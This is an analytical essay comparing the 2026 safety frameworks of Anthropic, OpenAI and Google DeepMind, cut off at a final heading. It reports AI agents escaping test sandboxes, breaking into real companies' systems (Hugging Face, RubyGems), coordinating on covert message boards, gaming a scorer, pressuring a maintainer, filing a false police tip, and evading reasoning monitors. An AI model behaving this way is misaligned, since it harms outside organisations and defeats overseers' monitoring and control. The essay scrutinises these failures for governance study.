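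METR reviewed the August report as part of an 11-week study of Anthropic's research. It estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff with access to the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, which shows how far productivity and progress can diverge. METR's confidence interval is too wide to establish whether the rate has doubled, but METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold appeared to have been crossed, in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

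On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, a document that securities law requires to be accurate. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so readers of the safety policy had to find the decision in the prospectus. Anthropic based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. That statement is compatible with the announcement, which concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

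Readers also cannot check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word about the policy's most important threshold.

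Crossing the threshold makes outside review mandatory for heavily redacted Risk Reports, but it does not require Anthropic to stop anything. The company's plan also calls for the security and monitoring projects on its roadmap. Anthropic had expected to finish most of these projects by early 2027, when it thought it might plausibly reach the threshold, but it reached the threshold first. The deadline for comprehensive monitoring of its AI development is 1 January 2027, and the deadline for its main security programme is July 2027.

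### No threshold for cyberattacks or computer use

None of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks or the ordinary use of a computer or browser, although METR's comparison of company frameworks found that cyberattacks are among the dangers companies most often include. Anthropic limits the RSP to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves other harms to documents such as its usage policy.

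Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd "even now" to leave cyber risks out of the main analysis. He understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the danger in practice. The roadmap includes a system for investigating cyberattacks, but it is meant to catch customers who misuse Claude. An agent breaking into a computer during one of Anthropic's own tests is a different problem, which arose in 2026.

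### The incidents of 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without authorisation, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked back the letter, according to policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

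A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached an outside system. It can also explain the break-in only if the model had reason to think the system was part of the test. Another test that July, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, provides evidence on a similar question. In that test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm.

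For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, so it is hard to attribute the attacks to confusion about what was real. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so the result is weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

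Anthropic reported further cases on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable.

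The misalignment analysis in Anthropic's August Risk Report focuses on two of the company's most capable models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. That is the right priority for preventing a catastrophe, but a weaker model with internet access, such as one from Anthropic's line of small, cheap Haiku models, can still file a false police report.

The RSP required very little of Anthropic in any of these cases. The incidents did not involve chemical or biological weapons, a doubling of research speed, or sabotage that could make a global catastrophe more likely. The policy sets no deadline for telling the public or the affected organisation about an incident. Its 30-day rule applies when Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, and a single break-in would not necessarily lead to that finding.

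Under the RSP, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with what a Risk Report describes, or track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. The August report lists the isolation of models during training and testing among its safeguards, so a failure of isolation could count as such a deviation. But the reports come three to six months apart, so the policy allows slower disclosure than Anthropic made.

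Anthropic's most direct response was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It made that change outside the RSP, and none of the goals it added to its public roadmap ten days later dealt with containing models during tests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its own staff's. The evaluators' work will include reporting incidents, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Their reporting could shorten delays like the one in Philadelphia, provided they can publish without waiting for the company's approval.

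In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. It also put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic slowed down on its own while Google was releasing new models, nine months after removing the promise to do so from its policy.

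Anthropic also now bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference fits the collective-action argument, since Anthropic is asking for a much longer delay when its competitors would have to accept it too.

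## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold for cyberattacks, which Anthropic's current policy lacks. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models nevertheless broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during a test of the models' hacking ability. Most of the framework concerns what OpenAI must do before it releases a model, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

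### High and Critical

OpenAI adopted the framework in December 2023 and issued version 2 on 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability under it: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each category has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens up a new kind of route. For example, a High model in the biological and chemical category could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The table gives the thresholds for the other two categories.

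| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws | Apply strong security controls, guard against misuse when releasing the model, and guard against misalignment when using it internally on a large scale |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets from a general instruction | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
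| Self-improvement, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Apply strong security controls |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

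In a fifth of the time, an advance like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take about four weeks. Anthropic's numerical test is a doubling of the rate of progress, so OpenAI's threshold for having to stop is much higher.

The duty to halt is also weaker than it looks, because it lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides which are good enough. Version 2 does not specify any for Critical models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

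Version 1 tracked autonomy as a separate category, which is why OpenAI tested whether Operator could earn money and rent servers. Version 2 split that category. Self-improvement stayed on the tracked list, while long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack over many steps without human direction, moved to a list of "research categories". OpenAI studies these but sets no thresholds for them because it considers its understanding of the dangers too immature.

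Under the framework, autonomy matters mainly in combination with another dangerous ability. If a model is High in any tracked category, OpenAI must prepare a report on its safeguards against misalignment. Fifteen months before the break-in, OpenAI warned in the framework that a model capable of both autonomy and hacking might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that the company relies on to track every other risk.

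The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group, makes the final decisions and can act without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee chair's oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025. The committee can stop a release it considers unsafe, but that power matters little for a model the company does not release.

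The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published by OpenAI, repeats this last condition. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and being more protective than a careless rival is not hard. Anthropic's clauses about competitors instead describe when Anthropic would slow down.

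### ChatGPT agent's biology rating

OpenAI first rated a model High in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make a biological weapon, but it applied the rating as a precaution and activated the corresponding safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already set out its preparations in June 2025, as its models approached the biology threshold.

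This is how the framework is supposed to work. OpenAI anticipated a dangerous ability, built safeguards against people who might misuse it, and released the product with those safeguards. The rating protected the public at release, but the trouble in 2026 happened before a model was released.

### RubyGems, May 2026

On 11 May 2026, OpenAI's agents began flooding RubyGems, a service where programmers share code written in the Ruby language, with malicious packages. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that there were more than 2,000 packages and that RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days. The agents were using the packages to fetch documents that anyone could have downloaded for free from UK local government websites.

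OpenAI said its agents had been carrying out "benign tasks", in a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The tasks may have been benign, but the agents' methods included trying to steal users' credentials through a previously unreported flaw. RubyGems found no evidence that they succeeded and could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages.

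Three independent researchers, not OpenAI, made OpenAI's role public four months later, on 11 September. They had noticed that hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field. The methods also resembled those of OpenAI agents that had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the researchers believe OpenAI never told RubyGems it was responsible.

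Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, points out that either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face break-in, or it knew about the attack and decided not to contact the victim. The first possibility is more worrying for safety, because a company cannot report or learn from attacks it cannot find.

### From a message board to Hugging Face

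The Hugging Face break-in also traces back to training tasks in May that agents could not complete. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes an agent that had to fill in a spreadsheet from online files on 8 May, although OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent kept trying for a long time. Four days later, another agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file on a shared service that supplied software to the test machines. Other agents found such notes and replied, and agents used the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

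On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the shared service. A security alert went off the next day. Responding staff traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The run continued until the service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, closed the gaps it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp at the time that the message board existed or why it mattered.

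The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that some tasks were impossible because the software could not be broken into in the specified way. On 8 July, agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board and got back onto the internet.

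Two days later an agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that they staged the attack from an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, which Hugging Face called an "attack launchpad". Modal said its own infrastructure was not compromised.

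Hugging Face shut the agents out after two days and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, the agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems and eventually gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents reached the internet and several days after Hugging Face had shut them out. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July.

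METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some declined to take part, saying the attack was unethical or outside their task, while others raised the same objections and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then treated a "GO" posted by another agent as permission.

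In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR, however, found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier. METR's explanation rests on about 1,300 transcripts and is more convincing. It means that hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

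METR's study was only partly independent. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which left out the warnings in May, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but received free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged making some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its findings. The findings about how the agents behaved are therefore much firmer than anything outsiders know about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings.

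### What the framework required during a test

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, High for cybersecurity. Its August account of the incident gives no rating for the other, an internal research model that led the attack and that OpenAI described as even more capable than Sol. The framework also applies to "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the state of the art.

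The framework does not define internal deployment, so it is unclear whether a test counts. It leaves such cases to the Safety Advisory Group. If the July test did count, it was surely large-scale, since METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and OpenAI would have needed strong safeguards against misalignment. The framework's examples include having another AI system supervise the agents' actions, and OpenAI had no such monitoring on this test. If the test did not count, OpenAI could run a High model on that scale without those safeguards simply because the purpose was to measure the model.

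The framework also encouraged part of what went wrong. OpenAI is supposed to find out what an attacker could do with a model by testing a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests. That makes sense, because a model that refuses to hack will look less capable than it is. But the framework has no specific standard for containing a model whose restraints OpenAI has removed. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

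Unlike refusals, a monitor that only raises an alarm does not lower a model's score. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so it could have monitored this test without distorting the measurement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

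The security controls are easier to assess, because the framework requires them for a High model while OpenAI is still developing it. They include isolating workloads, limiting access to what each job needs and having staff on call day and night to respond to incidents. OpenAI had isolated the test machines and had staff on call, but several of the controls failed in practice. Many research jobs shared a single credential for the service that the agents took over, and the staff who investigated the June alert let the run continue.

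It is therefore hard to show that OpenAI broke its framework, mainly because so much depends on terms that OpenAI interprets itself. The framework also does not require OpenAI to tell outsiders when a model has harmed them, so RubyGems could not have relied on it for notice. In Europe, any duty to report such incidents has to come from EU law.

### The August pauses and Astra

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided job by job which could resume. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the attack, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

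OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, disclosed a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. These decisions were costly, and OpenAI made them while competing with other companies for customers and investors.

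OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical. Version 2 of the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had halted much of the work on Astra, but some training and testing continued under the new controls. The company could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then, since it described them in its announcements. However, it had not published the framework update that it had expected to make before reaching Critical. OpenAI has since released versions of Astra to the public.

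OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework, which the press reported as a rewrite. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI did not attribute the changes solely to the break-in. The break-in was plausibly not the only cause, because Astra alone would have required new rules.

It is less clear who was in charge of the framework at the time. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

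### Monitoring, and a test of it in September

The largest permanent change was to monitoring. OpenAI now requires it for all training by reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, OpenAI requires it whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring, which customers never see, adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies by task.

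The system first uses lightweight detectors to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A second AI model then reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can reconstruct what happened before the system alerts a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the detectors clear. OpenAI's most advanced training runs skip the detectors and go straight to the AI reviewer. In October the reviewer still checked these runs at the end of each turn or when an agent summarised its earlier work, and OpenAI was working towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

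To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been ample time to stop the attack. But OpenAI had used its investigation of the July incident to make the monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar behaviour. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they received one and let the run continue.

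A better test came on 20 September, when a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Under OpenAI's August procedure, staff were expected to pause a run after 30 minutes if they could not show that a top-level alert was false.

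Detection had improved since July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice. The weak point was now deciding to intervene. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, its second such pause in three months. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. It works even if the job's own software does not act on the instruction, and if Control Room itself fails, it blocks all the jobs that depend on it. Control Room fixes the mechanical part of the September failure, but a person or a monitor still has to decide to use it.

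### Safety cases without a new framework

OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning that cover how to train models to behave, contain them and monitor them. The guidelines do not apply to internal or external deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes a passage in which OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

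Six weeks later, OpenAI had turned this aspiration into a requirement that every research job in which a model acts as an agent have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). The requirement is stricter than anything in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, and it applies at the stage where the July break-in happened. Its effect will depend on which safety cases OpenAI is willing to reject.

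On 18 November, OpenAI described its whole approach, from training through internal use to release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access. Once a model is in internal use, however, staff can give it much wider access, including to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages. OpenAI then relies more heavily on the model's training and on live monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the account. An agent with that access has less need to escape, because it can already reach much of what the July agents broke in to reach.

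OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 of the framework by early December 2026. In September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and the November account describes the company's practices but does not replace version 2. OpenAI now sells a Critical model, but its published framework still contains no safeguards for models at that level.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The Preparedness Framework covers OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The gap between that framework and OpenAI's practice matters more because the public has no other full statement of the company's voluntary commitments.

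### Fast change, after the harm

Defenders of voluntary frameworks can point to how quickly OpenAI acted. Within four weeks of disclosing the break-in, it had paused training, tightened its test environments and accepted a large new monitoring cost. The EU took eight months to pass a law that mainly postponed existing duties, which was fast for the EU. OpenAI specified a monitoring system in August, found a weakness in September and had a remedy running by November, faster than any legislature could have done.

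But the four weeks are counted from the public disclosure. OpenAI announced the changes 14 weeks after the RubyGems attack began. In that time, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission, and the on-call staff let a compromised test continue. OpenAI already had the monitoring technology, and it estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It extended its monitoring to these tests only after the breach became public. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

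This criticism is stronger than the defence, because OpenAI's framework had already identified the danger of a model that could hack its way past containment. OpenAI lacked a clear rule that this danger counted during testing, and somebody with the authority and the incentive to stop a test before it harmed an outsider.

OpenAI introduced the monitoring requirement quickly through management decisions, without changing its framework. It could drop the requirement just as quickly without amending its published commitments, and the 20% cost will give it a reason to consider doing so if competitors spend less.

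## Google DeepMind's framework and independent checks on company promises

In May 2024, Google DeepMind became the third leading AI developer to adopt a safety framework, which it has revised three times since. OpenAI's framework is unclear about whether safeguards apply to a model under test. Google's is clearer about work inside the company, where it requires few safeguards beyond protecting the model from theft. When a Gemini model under test broke into three real companies' systems in May 2026, the framework required Google to do almost nothing in response.

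### Critical and tracked levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area of AI research and misalignment. Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Google does not quantify "significant" or "severe", whereas OpenAI defines severe harm by the number of deaths and the financial losses in dollars.

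| Level | What the model can do | Security for the model's weights | When other safeguards are mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks (critical) | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ | Release outside Google |
| AI research, acceleration (critical) | Speed up AI development so much that progress is substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 | Release outside Google and high-risk internal use |
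| AI research, automation (critical) | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost | Level 4 | Release outside Google and high-risk internal use |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Whatever Google judges adequate | Release outside Google and high-risk internal use |

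The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google added level 2+, which gives extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4 for it to work.

Google normally tests a new frontier model against these levels before first releasing it. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model reaches that threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches a critical level, Google must write a safety case, and an internal body must accept the remaining risk before release. The tracked level for stealth requires periodic assessments of the danger from misalignment, but no safety case. If Google finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

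"High-risk internal use" covers uses such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure, but not further development. Google could therefore keep training a model that can replace its own researchers if it protects the weights well enough, and it may judge its security adequate if it matches other companies' security for similar models. Exempting development makes some sense where the risk is misuse, because criminals cannot use a model that is still in the lab. But the exemption depends on the model doing no damage before release, and OpenAI's experience in July showed that a model can do damage before then.

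Google can also treat its rivals' weak safeguards as a reason to release a model. If an equally capable model is already public with few protections, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI has a similar clause but, unlike Google, must announce publicly when it uses the clause.

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* listed autonomy as a separate area of risk. Google has since removed that area, so none of the three leading companies now has a threshold at which general autonomy alone requires stronger safeguards. The stealth level is Google's nearest equivalent.

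The new section on governance is a single paragraph that names no committee or official. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement, but considers the update an improvement overall. According to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Quartz, Google has also moved 90 of the risk assessors who make those judgements out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. Several of them worried about losing independence and access to developers. Helen King, who leads the team, said it would keep its access, computing resources and headcount.

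### A cautious release

Google applied the new levels to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Argon from the public at first. Google gave it instead to a group of trusted cyber defenders. The defenders and Google's internal teams were to get a version without the cyber guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google also monitors Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it while it is working.

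In October Google published *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a 217-page safety report. Google could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, or the tracked level for stealth. It found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research, though AI had automated some parts of the work.

This is much better disclosure than in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety documentation it had promised governments (Fortune, 2025), but the contents are less reassuring. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that the model can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. The model also recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did. Reasoning monitors are the only safeguard Google names for internal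 use at the stealth level, so a model that can evade them weakens the plan for that threshold.

### Three break-ins during a test

The incident in May involved an earlier model. The evaluation company Irregular had set Gemini a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the fictional company shared its name with a real one and that Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter real companies' systems.

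Google says that Gemini stopped each time it identified the target as real. If so, it behaved better than OpenAI's agents, many of which kept attacking Hugging Face after identifying it. But Gemini stopped only after getting in. A model would be safer if it checked who its target was before guessing passwords.

Irregular notified Google in late July. Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but disclosed the incident publicly only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL's Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because Gemini did no harm, and compared the incident to a bug bounty. The comparison is poor because a company that offers a bug bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws in its systems, and nothing suggests that these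 three invited Gemini.

Google's framework has little bearing on the three break-ins. Giving Irregular a model might count as a release outside Google, but Google can skip the full assessment for small groups of trusted testers if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It promises to learn from incidents in the areas the framework covers. It only "aims" to inform governments, and only when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The break-ins caused no reported damage and fall far below that threshold. Google told the victims, though its framework did not require it to.

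A tracked level for cyberattacks would be the obvious way to address harm on this scale. Google has not created one, though it has created tracked levels for weapons and misalignment and says it may add more.

Irregular confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues had led to incidents with other companies' models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had similar break-ins. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for the tests. A framework that one company writes for itself is poorly suited to preventing a failure at a contractor that several companies share. Those companies would need a common standard for containing models during outside tests.

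### Counting clauses and grading companies

Most outside measurement of safety frameworks is based on documents. In its December 2025 comparison, METR recorded which of nine elements appeared in each of twelve company frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for release and some form of accountability, and all but Naver's cover protecting model weights. Only seven include the aim of drawing out a model's full abilities during tests; those from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not. This omission is serious because a test that doesn't draw out those abilities can make a dangerous model appear to be below its threshold.

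Twenty companies had promised a framework at the Seoul summit or afterwards, so at least eight had not published one by then. METR's count also shows only that a clause exists, and some clauses have changed. It lists Anthropic and Google among the eight companies with conditions for halting development, but both have replaced the versions it used. Anthropic has since dropped its general promise to pause. In Google's current version, only inadequate security can make further development unacceptable at a critical level.

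The Future of Life Institute, a US think tank, released the most recent broad grading, its *AI Safety Index* (2026), on 7 July. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies, using public information and the companies' answers to a survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* lists the six areas graded: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grade for safety frameworks is based on four indicators. The table adds scores from the previous edition, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and shows whether METR listed a framework for each company in December 2025.

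| Company | Overall grade | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Grade for safety framework | Framework in METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | D- | No |
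| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | No |

Small differences in grade mean very little, since OpenAI fell from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is too large to dismiss, but part of it may reflect who cooperated, since the four lowest-scoring companies are also the four that did not answer the survey. Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models and scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

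The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause at dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They called this "moving the goalposts". These four companies have the highest grades for their frameworks, so a good grade doesn't mean that a company has kept its earlier commitments.

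The index is also a weak guide to how a company runs its tests. OpenAI came first in risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. The day after the index came out, agents in one of OpenAI's own tests got onto the internet, and they later broke into Hugging Face. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly recommends using the scores to compare companies' governance, since they do not certify how safely any model performs.

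Checking whether a safeguard works requires access to the company. In a study published in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading the Responsible Scaling Policy would not have revealed them. The public learns much more from this kind of check than from a letter grade, but it covers one system at one company and needs the company's consent.

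### Deleted files and wrong purchases

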